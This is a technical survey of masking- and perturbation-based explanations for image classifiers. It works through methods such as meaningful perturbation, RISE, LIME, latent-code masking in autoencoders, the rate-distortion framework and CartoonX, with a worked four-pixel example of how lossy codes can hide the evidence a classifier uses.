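# Explaining image classifiers by masking or perturbing autoencoder latent codes, and how far such explanations can be trusted

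## Masking, autoencoders and the data manifold

An image classifier is a trained model that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for each class it was trained on. It returns these scores without showing what produced them. A classifier may give a photograph 0.99 for "flute" because of the flute, the player's hands or the concert hall behind them, and anyone who acts on such scores, such as a radiologist, needs to know which parts of the image they depend on. Masking-based explanation hides part of the image, runs the classifier again and uses the change in the score to measure how much the hidden part mattered. The result is usually a saliency map, an image that marks how much each pixel matters for the score. Some methods use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list,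 and alter the numbers instead of the pixels.

### Explaining a score by removal

Removal is a broad idea. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) traces 26 explanation methods to it and tells them apart by how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they watch, and how they boil the results down to one figure per feature. The idea is still in use. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, count a visual cue as evidence for class $c$ when taking it out lowers the score $f_c$ of that class:

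$$\Delta = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ without the cue}).$$

One of their datasets has birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so they can swap the background without changing the bird. Most users have ordinary photographs with no such second version, so they have to choose a replacement value for the masked region.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned the choice of what to hide into an optimisation problem. Their mask $m$ gives every pixel $u$ a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it. With an average colour $\mu_0$ as the replacement value, the masked image is

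$$x_m(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1-m(u))\,\mu_0 .$$

They also tried random noise in place of $\mu_0$, and a heavy blur of the region itself. The "deletion game" then looks for the smallest deletion that makes the score collapse:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \lambda \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + f_c(x_m).$$

The first term penalises every deleted pixel, the second is the score that the mask has to lower, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the first relative to the second. The "preservation game" looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the score high, by minimising $\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(x_m)$. The two games can give different answers for the same image. If a photograph shows two dogs, keeping one may be enough to preserve the score for "dog", while lowering the score requires deleting both.

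Gradient descent finds the mask in about 300 steps. In one example, a learned blur lowered the score for "flute" from 0.9973 to 0.0007. In another picture, which the classifier labelled "chocolate sauce" with a score of 0.610, the mask covered the spoon. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box around the spoon, the score fell to 0.015, compared with 0.351 when they blurred a box around the jar of sauce. They suspect that the training pictures with that label show more spoons than jars. A person asked to outline the chocolate sauce would be unlikely to pick the spoon. This is why researchers distinguish a faithful explanation, which shows what the classifier uses, from one that only looks plausible.

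Later work sometimes blurred that distinction. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained a network to produce masks and scored the masks by how well they located objects. With a fixed classifier, the best single training term gave a localisation error of 39.7 percent, and combining a term for the kept part of the image with one for the removed part lowered it to 35.7 percent. Training the classifier along with the masks lowered it further, to 33.4 percent. But masks trained jointly in this way pick out whatever any classifier might use, and Phang and colleagues warn that they may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

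The mask games need the classifier's gradients. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without them. They cover the image with $N$ random masks $M_i$, record the score each time, and give pixel $p$ the average score over the masks that left it visible:

$$S(p) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(p).$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, so hidden pixels become black, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ corrects for how often a pixel is visible. The method makes each mask by smoothly enlarging a 7×7 grid of zeros and ones to the size of the image and shifting it by a random amount. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one standard classifier (VGG16) and 8,000 for another (ResNet-50). The method is simple, but using so many masks makes it slow.

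LIME is older and better known; by January 2025 more than 21,000 papers had cited it, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first cut the image into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A list $s$ of zeros and ones says which superpixels stay and which turn grey. LIME draws many such lists, obtains the score of each greyed image $x_s$, and fits a linear model $g(s) = w \cdot s$ by minimising

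$$\sum_s \pi(x_s)\,\bigl(f_c(x_s) - g(s)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi(x_s) = \exp\!\left(-D(x,x_s)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

so that samples close to the original, by the distance $D$, count for more. The weights $w$ are the explanation. The default settings that *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports are 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Knab and colleagues list the standing complaints: repeated runs can disagree, and a linear model may fit the classifier badly even near the image in question.

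### What the patch does to the score

All these methods assume that the patch itself does not affect the score. But training photographs contain hardly any grey rectangles, so a fall in the score may come from the patch and have little to do with what it covers.

Fong and Vedaldi encountered this problem in their own masks. One mask lowered the score for "maypole" from 0.9568 to zero by adding sharp-edged shapes to the sky, while leaving the pole visible. Another added swirls along the rim of an espresso cup, with the same effect on the "espresso" score. To prevent this, they learned the mask on a coarse grid, penalised abrupt changes in it, and shifted it at random during the search. They also preferred blur to flat colour or noise, which produce sharp edges more easily. These changes keep the search from producing artefacts that lower the score. Random masks can still produce artefacts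 by chance, and Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of a photograph on a blank canvas may well be mistaken for a balloon.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16×16 patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded how ResNet-50 classified them. It labelled a flatworm with random patches missing a "crossword puzzle", which the masking pattern resembles. With half of each image gone, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Masking also affects explanations. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different replacement colours, the resulting maps agreed with one another barely more than random maps would. Deleting the regions that LIME ranked highest flipped the prediction about as fast as deleting regions at random.

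The same fault can hide a good map as well as flatter a bad one. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency maps for a breast MRI classifier by removing patches in order of their supposed importance and tracking the classifier's confidence. A low area under the confidence curve means that the map found what mattered. They repeated the test with several ways of removing a patch:

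| How the patch goes | Random order | Best saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Black, darker than anything in the test scans | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| White, brighter than anything in the test scans | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Lowest intensity found in the scan itself | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 |

With black patches, the best map is hardly better than chance, because removing anything ruins the prediction. The maps separate clearly from chance under attention masking, which excludes the chosen patches from the network's internal computation. They also do so when the patches are filled with a constant value from within the scan's own range, which suggests that much of the problem comes from values that were absent from the classifier's training data. These results come from one classifier, which is right 57 percent of the time on three classes, and the exact figures may not hold for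 others.

Attention masking works only for transformers, which process an image as a set of separate patches. Jain and colleagues used a similar method, dropping the masked patches entirely, and the bias largely disappeared. For ResNet-50 they had to retrain on masked images, so the explanation describes the retrained classifier. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, avoid retraining by fitting a linear correction to the classifier's output scores, so that masked images yield the predictions of the unmasked ones. In their example, a classifier correctly labels a brain scan "tumor", but the label changes to "healthy" when irrelevant regions are masked, even though the tumour is still visible. The correction reduced the bias on several medical datasets and improved LIME's rankings on the MRI data. It is a strong alternative to methods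 that change the image, though the explanation describes the corrected outputs rather than the original ones. Other methods fill the masked region with generated content, as in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025).

### The data manifold

The problem with a grey patch can be described geometrically. A greyscale picture of 64×64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in 4,096-dimensional space, and nearly all points in that space look like television static. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) discusses a set of 698 such pictures of one sculpted face. Researchers widely believe that three numbers account for the differences among them, two for the position of the camera and one for the lighting. As those three numbers vary, the picture moves along a curved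 three-dimensional surface in that space, which is the data manifold of these pictures. A picture with half of the face painted grey is off-manifold, because no camera position or lighting could have produced it.

The number of dimensions is seldom this clear. Even for the sculpted face, the estimates that Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compare range from 3.49 to 25.71. For the digit 1 in MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 handwritten digits, they range from 7.92 to 84.66, while the accepted range is 8 to 11. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) also reports dimensions well below the number of pixels for ImageNet and several other collections. It seems safe to conclude that natural images occupy few dimensions, but the exact number is much less certain.

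Training data cannot cover the space outside the data manifold. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) calculate in *Mathematics of Data Science* that 100 evenly spaced points sample a line of length one at intervals of 0.01, while a five-dimensional cube needs 10 billion points for the same spacing. With thousands of dimensions, training provides almost no information about what a classifier should do away from the manifold, and its output there is extrapolation.

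### Encoders, decoders and the bottleneck

An autoencoder learns an approximation to this surface from examples. Its encoder $E$ turns an image $x$ into a latent code $z = E(x)$, and its decoder $D$ turns the code back into an image. For the sculpted face, a code of three numbers might do: 4,096 pixel values go in, three numbers pass through the middle, and 4,096 pixel values come out. The number of values in the code is the bottleneck size. Training minimises the average of

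$$\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2 ,$$

the reconstruction error in pixels, and the narrow middle stops the network from simply copying its input. Everything the decoder can draw lies on a surface with no more dimensions than the code has entries. If the decoder is linear, the surface is flat; *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains how a nonlinear decoder lets it bend, so that it can follow the data. Quite short codes can work for simple images. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites an autoencoder that rebuilt MNIST digits accurately from five numbers.

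A variational autoencoder, or VAE, encodes each image as a probability distribution $q(z \mid x)$ and decodes a random draw from it. Its training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\bigl[\log p(x \mid z)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\bigr).$$

The first term is again a reconstruction error. The second measures how much the distribution differs from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian. Minimizing it keeps the codes together in one region of latent space, the space of all possible codes. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) notes that removing the noise and the prior term leaves an ordinary autoencoder.

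### Changing the code instead of the pixels

Latent masking encodes the image, replaces some entries of the code with zero or an average value, decodes the result and passes it to the classifier. The mask games also work on latent codes, since one can mask any representation that converts back into pixels. *Context-dependent manifold learning* (2026) describes an ideal in which one can encode any data point, manipulate its code and decode it. The hope is that the decoder returns a natural image without the masked feature, such as the same face without its glasses, with skin and eyebrows where the frame used to be. A fall in the classifier's score would then be evidence about the glasses, since no grey patch could have caused it. If the change switches the predicted class, the decoded picture is a counterfactual image.

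Explaining a classifier by editing latent codes requires an autoencoder that reconstructs images well. Suppose a photograph scores 0.99 for "flute", its reconstruction scores 0.70 before any edit to the code, and the edited version scores 0.60. The score fell by 0.39 from the original, but the autoencoder alone accounts for 0.29 of that. Comparing the edited image with the reconstruction isolates the 0.10 drop due to the edit. However, if the decoder has already lost fine texture, no edit to the code can test how that texture affects the score.

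The code must also be small. A mask over ten entries is easier to search and interpret than one over thousands of pixels, and a short code gives the decoder fewer ways to produce images off the manifold. If the code were as long as the image, the autoencoder could copy its input, and masking the code would be equivalent to masking pixels. However, the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a current image generator, notes that aggressive compression damages reconstruction. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of such systems, lists the balance between compression and reconstruction among the field's unresolved choices.

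Meeting both requirements is not enough. *Generative Models* (2026) points out that an encoder of unlimited capacity could number $N$ images from 1 to $N$, and a matching decoder could look each one up. The code would be a single number and the reconstruction perfect, but nothing would determine what the decoder outputs for 17.5. Real autoencoders are less extreme, but masking may also produce a code where the encoder put no training image, and the decoded picture may then be off-manifold in ways that are harder to notice than a grey square. A natural picture can also mislead. If an autoencoder learned from photographs in which chocolate sauce always comes with a spoon, an edit that removes the sauce may remove the spoon as well, and a classifier that relies on the spoon alone will appear to rely on the sauce.

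## Masking latent codes in the rate-distortion framework

The rate-distortion explanation framework extends the mask games of Fong and Vedaldi to any list of numbers that can be converted back into an image. Its name comes from the theory of lossy compression, which studies how far one can shrink a file before the restored version differs too much from the original. In this framework, masking reduces the information kept from the input, and the goal is to preserve the classifier's output rather than the picture. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) introduced the idea for pixels. It defines the relevant pixels as the smallest set that, when held fixed, keeps the output nearly the same for almost any values of the other pixels. Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, extended the idea to musical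 notes and maps of radio signals. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, generalized it to any representation of the input, including the latent code of an autoencoder.

### The formulation

Kolek and colleagues write the image as

$$x = f(h_1, \dots, h_k),$$

where the representation function $f$ builds an image from $k$ components. (In the earlier formulas $f$ was the classifier's score. From here on $f$ builds images, and $\Phi$ is the classifier.) If the components are pixels, $f$ just copies them. If they are the strengths and phases of the frequencies in a sound, $f$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the frequencies up again. A component may be one number or several, such as the three colour values of a pixel, and $f$ need not be linear.

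Given a mask $s$ over the components, one draws replacement values $v$ from a chosen distribution $\mathcal{V}_s$ and builds the altered image

$$y = f\bigl(s \odot h + (1-s) \odot v\bigr).$$

This is the masking formula of the previous section moved inside $f$: the mixing of old and new values happens among the components, and $f$ turns the mixture into an image. The expected distortion measures how far the classifier's output moves on average:

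$$\mathrm{dist}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mathcal{V}_s}\bigl[d(\Phi(x), \Phi(y))\bigr].$$

For a classifier, $d$ is usually the squared difference between the two scores of the predicted class. The average over many draws of $v$ matters because a component might look irrelevant under one lucky replacement. The explanation is the mask that solves

$$\min_{s \in \{0,1\}^k} \mathrm{dist}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert s \rVert_0 \le \ell,$$

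where $\lVert s \rVert_0$ counts the components kept and $\ell$ is the sparsity limit, the largest number one is willing to keep. This is close to the preservation game, with one difference. Fong and Vedaldi reward a mask for keeping the score high, whereas a squared difference also penalises a mask that pushes the score above its original value.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for inputs of realistic size; Kutyniok (2022), in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence*, calls it computationally infeasible. Kolek and colleagues offer three approximations. The ℓ1 relaxation allows masks with values between 0 and 1 and replaces the hard limit with a price $\lambda$ per unit of mask:

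$$\min_{s \in [0,1]^k} \mathrm{dist}(s) + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1.$$

If the classifier and $f$ are differentiable, gradient descent can search for the mask. The problem is not convex in general, so the search may not find the best mask.

The Bernoulli relaxation keeps the masks binary but makes them random. Each component stays with probability $\theta_i$, and the search adjusts these probabilities:

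$$\min_{\theta \in [0,1]^k} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathrm{Ber}(\theta)}\bigl[\mathrm{dist}(s) + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1\bigr].$$

Gradients do not pass through the sampling of a binary mask, so in practice one samples from the concrete distribution, a smooth substitute whose values lie mostly near 0 or 1 at low temperature. The difference between the two relaxations probably matters more for latent codes than for pixels. While half-masking a pixel only makes its shade slightly wrong, half-masking a code produces a new code, which the decoder may turn into something found in neither the image nor the replacement.

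The last approximation, matching pursuit, starts with every component masked and at each step restores the one that lowers the distortion most. With ten components, it tries at most 55 additions, while a full search compares 1,024 masks. It becomes slow as $k$ grows because each step tests every component still masked.

### A decoder in the place of f

Kolek and colleagues remark that their formulation also covers cases where "the signal is the output of a decoder or generative model", with the latent variables as the components $h_i$, but they do not develop this idea. Their experiments mask the pixels and wavelet coefficients of photographs, the Fourier components of musical notes, and the buildings and signal measurements on city maps. In the map experiment, a network estimates radio reception across a city from a map with a building missing. Using matching pursuit, they found that measurements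 in the missing building's shadow influenced the estimate most, which suggests that the network had inferred the building from the weak signal behind it. None of these representations is a learned code, and in all of them $f$ rebuilds the input from its components without loss.

The latent version follows from the general one by setting $h = E(x)$ and $f = D$:

1. Encode the image as $h = E(x)$ and set every entry of the mask $s$ to 1.
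2. Draw several replacement codes $v$, for instance from the prior of a VAE.
3. Decode each mixture, $y = D(s \odot h + (1-s) \odot v)$, and run the classifier on it.
4. Average the squared differences from the score of $x$ and add $\lambda \lVert s \rVert_1$.
5. Follow the gradient of this sum back through the classifier and the decoder to the mask, take a small step, and clip the mask to the range from 0 to 1.
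6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the mask settles, then decode variations of the entries it keeps to see what they control.

The framework assumes that $x = f(h)$ exactly, which holds for an image the decoder generated, but a photograph only satisfies $x \approx D(E(x))$. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* points out that keeping every component gives zero distortion in the pixel version. With an autoencoder, the reconstruction error remains even when every component is kept.

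Published experiments with this exact algorithm are hard to find. The closest appear in de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*. They take the replacement values from the code of another image $x'$ drawn from the data, splice the two codes together, decode the result and run the classifier on it. For a set $S$ of entries kept from $x$, with $s_S$ as the matching binary mask, they compute

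$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\Phi_c\bigl(D(s_S \odot E(x) + (1-s_S) \odot E(x'))\bigr)\bigr],$$

the expected score of class $c$. Steps 2 and 3 above are therefore the same. But de Mijolla and colleagues do not search for one best mask. They give each entry a Shapley value, which is the average change in $w$ when that entry joins the set, taken over all orders in which the set can form:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\,\bigl[w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S)\bigr].$$

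Shapley values show how much each entry contributes and in which direction, while an optimised mask shows which entries together are enough.

De Mijolla and colleagues tested the method on a problem where they knew the right answer. The dSprites images show simple white shapes that vary in shape, scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. Instead of a trained network, they used a fixed rule that sorts the images by the number of white pixels in the top half. The Shapley values were correctly largest for vertical position and scale, and small for the other factors. For one large sprite in the lower half, with no white pixels above the middle, vertical position accounted for most of the decision. Scale received a negative value because a large sprite would usually put more white pixels in the top half. A saliency map could not have separated scale from shape, because both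 affect the same pixels. The result is encouraging for latent masking, but the images are about the easiest one could choose, and the rule depends on factors the code represents.

### Four pixels

With a four-pixel image, we can check every mask by hand. Let $x = (0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6)$. The encoder stores the mean of each pair of pixels, so $h = (0.9, 0.5)$. The decoder copies each mean into both pixels of its pair, which gives the reconstruction $(0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5)$. We set $\lambda = 0.1$ and fix the replacement values at $v = (0.3, 0.3)$, so we don't need to average over them.

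One classifier computes the score $x_1 + x_2$, which is 1.8 for this image. Another computes $10(x_4 - x_3)$, which is 2. Both are raw scores, before any rescaling to between 0 and 1. The objective is the squared difference from the original score plus 0.1 for each entry kept.

| Mask | Altered image | Score $x_1+x_2$ | Objective | Score $10(x_4-x_3)$ | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 | 1.44 | 0 | 4.00 |
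| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0 | 4.10 |
| (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.6 | 1.54 | 0 | 4.10 |
| (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.8 | 0.20 | 0 | 4.20 |

For $x_1 + x_2$ the best mask is, correctly, $(1, 0)$. The classifier uses the first pair and ignores the second, so keeping the second pair adds 0.1 to the objective without reducing the distortion. The relaxations give the same mask or nearly the same one. Under the ℓ1 relaxation the objective is $1.44(1-s_1)^2 + 0.1(s_1+s_2)$, which is lowest at about $(0.965, 0)$, because near $s_1 = 1$ lowering $s_1$ slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the distortion. Under the Bernoulli relaxation the objective is $1.44(1-\theta_1) + 0.1(\theta_1+\theta_2)$, which is lowest at exactly $(1, 0)$.

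The method fails for $10(x_4 - x_3)$. This score depends only on the difference between the third and fourth pixels, but the encoder replaces both with their mean, so every image the decoder can produce has $x_3 = x_4$. The score therefore falls from 2 to 0 under all four masks. Since no mask lowers the distortion, the method selects the one with the lowest rate, which is the empty mask. This wrongly implies that nothing in the image matters to the classifier.

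One warning sign is that the distortion of the winning mask is 4 and stays at 4 even when the mask keeps everything. This sign disappears if we compare each altered image with the reconstruction instead of the original, which is otherwise the sensible way to isolate the effect of an edit. The distortion is then 0 for every mask, and the empty mask still wins but now looks like a perfect explanation. Shapley values have the same weakness. They always add up to the difference between the score with everything kept and the score with everything replaced, but keeping everything gives the reconstruction, not the original image. Here both scores are 0 and both Shapley values are 0, and the original image's score of 2 is not used in the calculation.

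A partly correct explanation may be harder to recognize as wrong than an empty one. Suppose a third classifier adds the two scores, giving $x_1 + x_2 + 10(x_4 - x_3) = 3.8$. The optimal mask is $(1, 0)$, as for the first classifier, with an objective of 4.1. It looks just as reasonable here, although more than half of the score comes from a contrast that no mask can reach.

A mask can also come out empty because $\lambda$ is too large. Heiß and colleagues tested whether an instrument classifier relies more on the magnitudes or the phases of the frequencies, using a mask with one entry for each. For guitars the importance was 0.0 for magnitude and 0.999 for phase, and for strings it was 1.0 and 0.0. For mallet instruments both values were low, at 0.005 and 0.217, which they attributed to $\lambda$ being high relative to the distortion for that class. In the four-pixel example, any $\lambda$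 above 1.44 would make the empty mask optimal for $x_1 + x_2$ too. Before concluding from an empty mask that the classifier uses nothing, one should check the distortion with everything kept and then try a smaller $\lambda$.

### What the reconstruction has to keep

The failure does not depend on the numbers chosen. For any mask, the change in the score splits into two parts:

$$\Phi(x) - \Phi(y) = \bigl[\Phi(x) - \Phi(D(h))\bigr] + \bigl[\Phi(D(h)) - \Phi(y)\bigr].$$

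The first bracket is the reconstruction error measured in the classifier's output. It does not depend on the mask, so only the second bracket differs between masks. If the reconstruction has lost the features the classifier uses, the first bracket is large and the second hardly varies, which leaves the search almost no basis for choosing between masks. The autoencoder must therefore preserve those features well enough that the first bracket is small compared with the changes that masking causes.

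Pixel error is a poor guide to whether this holds. In the example, the reconstruction is off by only 0.1 in two pixels, yet the second classifier's score drops from 2 to 0. A much larger error in the first two pixels would not have affected that classifier.

Real classifiers also depend on faint contrasts like the one given a weight of 10. De Mijolla and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to compare two classifiers that others had trained, an ordinary network and one trained to resist tiny adversarial changes. Masking Fourier components showed that the ordinary network relied on high frequencies, the finest detail in the image, while the resistant one relied mostly on large-scale structure. For one photograph, a change of at most 8/255 per pixel, barely visible to a person, switched the ordinary network's answer from "horse" to "ship", and the explanation traced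 the mistake to high-frequency components. An autoencoder is likely to lose this kind of fine detail first. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021), which uses a VAE to explain why a classifier is unsure, concedes that VAEs are arguably not the best models for sharp reconstruction.

Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting auto-encoders and segmentation methods for middle-level explanations of image classification systems*, correct for the autoencoder's reconstruction error by adding the residual $r = x - D(E(x))$ to the decoder's output, so that the classifier receives the original image exactly. They trained a VAE with ten latent variables on photographs of faces, and a standard classifier to label the faces male or female. They then traced the classifier's output back through the decoder to the ten variables. Varying the two most relevant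 variables seemed to change the length and style of the hair.

In the four-pixel example the residual is $(0, 0, -0.1, 0.1)$. Adding it to every altered image restores the contrast between the last two pixels, and the second classifier's score returns to 2. The mask never changes the residual, so the score is 2 and the distortion is 0 under every mask, and the empty mask is again optimal. The classifier now receives the right image, but the explanation still omits the contrast that the classifier relies on. Apicella and colleagues propagate relevance backwards instead of masking, so the calculation does not carry over exactly, but their residual is also a constant that belongs to none of the latent variables.

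Giving the residual its own mask entry works better, and the framework permits it because a component may consist of several numbers. If zeros replace the residual when it is masked, then keeping the residual and masking both means produces $(0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4)$, which scores 2 with a penalty of 0.1 and beats every other mask. This result correctly places the evidence outside the code, although it does not identify the contrast. A user would at least know that this autoencoder is unsuitable for explaining this classifier.

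Another approach is to use the classifier when training the code. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) train a small generative model to represent the data faithfully and to have latent factors that strongly affect the classifier's output when changed. For the second classifier, such training could give up one of the two means and store $x_4 - x_3$ instead. However, the terms of the explanation then depend on the classifier. Apicella and colleagues object to deriving concepts from the network being explained because this risks a short circuit between the two, so they train their autoencoders independently. Their objection has some force when comparing several classifiers in the same terms, but it seems weaker when the alternative is a code that leaves out the evidence the classifier uses.

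*Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) uses no decoder. Many photographs share the features people want in an explanation, such as "smiling" or "arched eyebrows", so no function can recover the original image from a list of them. The method therefore estimates the classifier's output for an altered list of features from its outputs on images with similar features, giving the closest the most weight. This avoids poor decoded images, but it cannot recover information that the features lack. The images $(0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6)$ and $(0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4)$ have the same pair means, but the second classifier scores them 2 and −2. An average over such neighbours is near 0, as it was with the decoder.

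### How long the code can be

One way to fix a lossy code is to make it longer. At the extreme, a code of four entries can store the four pixels themselves, so reconstruction is perfect, but masking the code is then the same as masking pixels. For $10(x_4 - x_3)$, the best mask correctly keeps the third and fourth pixels, with an objective of 0.2. Keeping only the fourth gives a score of 3 and an objective of 1.1, and keeping only the third gives a score of −1 and an objective of 9.1.

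There are $2^k$ binary masks for $k$ entries: 4 for the pair means, 16 for the pixels, 1,024 for a code of ten entries and more than $10^{15}$ for a code of fifty. Gradient descent avoids trying them all, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one. Exact Shapley values need a similar number of evaluations, which is why de Mijolla and colleagues want a low-dimensional code.

The entries of a long code also tend to lose their meaning. A mask is useful to a person only if each entry controls something they can recognise, which depends on how the code divides up the image. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an input of two numbers and a hypothetical classifier that responds to the direction of the point from the origin. If the point is described by its angle and distance, the classifier has a short explanation, because fixing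 the angle determines the output. There is no good explanation in ordinary x and y coordinates, because fixing either one leaves the output uncertain.

A short code does not guarantee meaningful entries either. In the dSprites experiment, de Mijolla and colleagues had to rotate the latent space to line up its position variables with horizontal and vertical, which they could do because they knew what the variables should be. They also explained a rule that checks whether a handwritten digit contains a closed hole, but the autoencoder had mixed stroke thickness with hole size, and one of its style variables blended sevens with nines. They conclude that "explanations are only as good as the chosen semantic representation". A longer code has more entries to inspect and more ways to spread one visible feature across several of them.

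A long code also hardly restricts what images the decoder can produce. Suppose the first two pixels of a natural four-pixel image always match, while the last two may differ. The decoder that copies pair means follows this rule under any mask, but the decoder that copies four pixels breaks it when a mask keeps the first pixel and replaces the second, giving the off-manifold image $(0.9, 0.3, \dots)$. The code must therefore be short enough to search, to read, and to keep the decoder from producing much besides natural images.

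The two conditions conflict because both depend on the decoder's range, the set of all images it can produce. The autoencoder can reconstruct an image accurately only if the range contains that image or one very close to it, but a masked image is sure to look natural only if the range contains little besides natural images. A longer code widens the range, which improves reconstruction but usually makes masked images less likely to look natural. Training to minimise pixel error makes the conflict worse, because the autoencoder uses the first entries of the code for whatever varies most across the image, such as overall brightness and large shapes. It captures faint contrasts last, even if the classifier depends heavily on them, so capturing them may require a very long code.

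In principle, the code has a right length. For the imaginary four-pixel world it is three, with one entry for the first pair of pixels, one for the third pixel and one for the fourth. This code reconstructs every natural image exactly and cannot produce an image that breaks the rule. For photographs, nobody knows the right length, because estimates of the data manifold's dimension disagree widely. The section on Latent Shift reports measurements of what happens when the code is too short or too long.

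A prior on the codes may also soften the conflict. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) reports consistent results even with latent spaces much larger than necessary, and attributes this to the Gaussian prior that governs its search for codes. The consistency seems to depend on how freely the code can move, which a prior can restrict as well as a short code can. However, the method follows a path through latent space instead of choosing among masks, so it avoids the growth of $2^k$, and the result may not carry over to masking.

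Grouping is another solution. De Mijolla and colleagues grouped the 224×224 Fourier components of a photograph into 25 frequency bands with one entry each, and Heiß and colleagues used only two entries, one for magnitude and one for phase. Both representations rebuild the input exactly and have few entries, each with a clear meaning. But grouping does not keep the altered inputs natural, since replacing one frequency band of a photograph with that of another image produces a picture that no camera would take.

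### CartoonX

CartoonX, which Kolek and colleagues present in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, uses a representation that reconstructs the image exactly. Its representation function is the inverse of the discrete wavelet transform. The transform describes an image as a very coarse version plus details at finer and finer scales, each with a place and an orientation. Up to scaling, one step of the simplest such transform turns the four pixels into two pair means and two half-differences, $(0.9, 0.5, 0, 0.1)$. The last two pixels can be recovered as $0.5 - 0.1$ and $0.5 + 0.1$, so the last coefficient holds the difference between them, which is the evidence that the autoencoder erased. If masked means are replaced with 0.3 and masked differences with 0, keeping only this coefficient gives the contrast classifier a score of 2 and the rate-distortion objective a value of 0.1.

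A photograph has about as many wavelet coefficients as pixels, so CartoonX fails the condition on length, as a learned code of that size would. Unlike the entries of a learned code, however, its coefficients have a fixed meaning. A few of them are enough to draw a *cartoon-like* image, one made of smooth areas with sharp edges between them, so the penalty on the mask pushes the explanation towards such an image.

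CartoonX uses the algorithm given above for latent codes, with wavelets in place of the autoencoder. The mask starts at 1 everywhere, and the search takes 2,000 gradient steps. Each step fills the masked coefficients with 64 samples of Gaussian noise, matched to the mean and spread of the image's own coefficients at the same scale. At the end, CartoonX multiplies the coefficients of the greyscale image by the mask and inverts the transform, which produces a picture rather than a saliency map. Large smooth areas need few coefficients and fine detail needs many, so any detail that survives probably mattered to the classifier, while the detail lost from blurred regions did not.

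In one example, the classifier gave the label "diaper" to a photograph of a man holding a dog. The CartoonX picture looks like a man holding a baby, and Kolek and colleagues suggest that the network associates diapers with babies and with that pose. In another, the classifier labelled a dog on a leopard-patterned armchair an "Egyptian cat", and the explanation combined the dog's head and parts of the chair into a shape resembling a cat. These readings are plausible, but they depend on a person recognising a shape in a blurred picture, and Kolek and colleagues also show cases in which nothing recognisable appears.

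They also ran a test on 100 random ImageNet photographs, keeping the coefficients or pixels that each method ranked highest and randomising the rest. CartoonX lowered the distortion fastest. Choosing wavelet coefficients at random was no better than choosing pixels at random, so the advantage does not come from the wavelets alone. However, the test favours CartoonX because it uses the same noise and nearly the same measure of distortion as the CartoonX search, and most of the competing methods optimise for neither. CartoonX is also slow. One explanation took about 45 seconds, against 34 for the pixel version and half a second for Integrated Gradients, which needs only the classifier's gradients.

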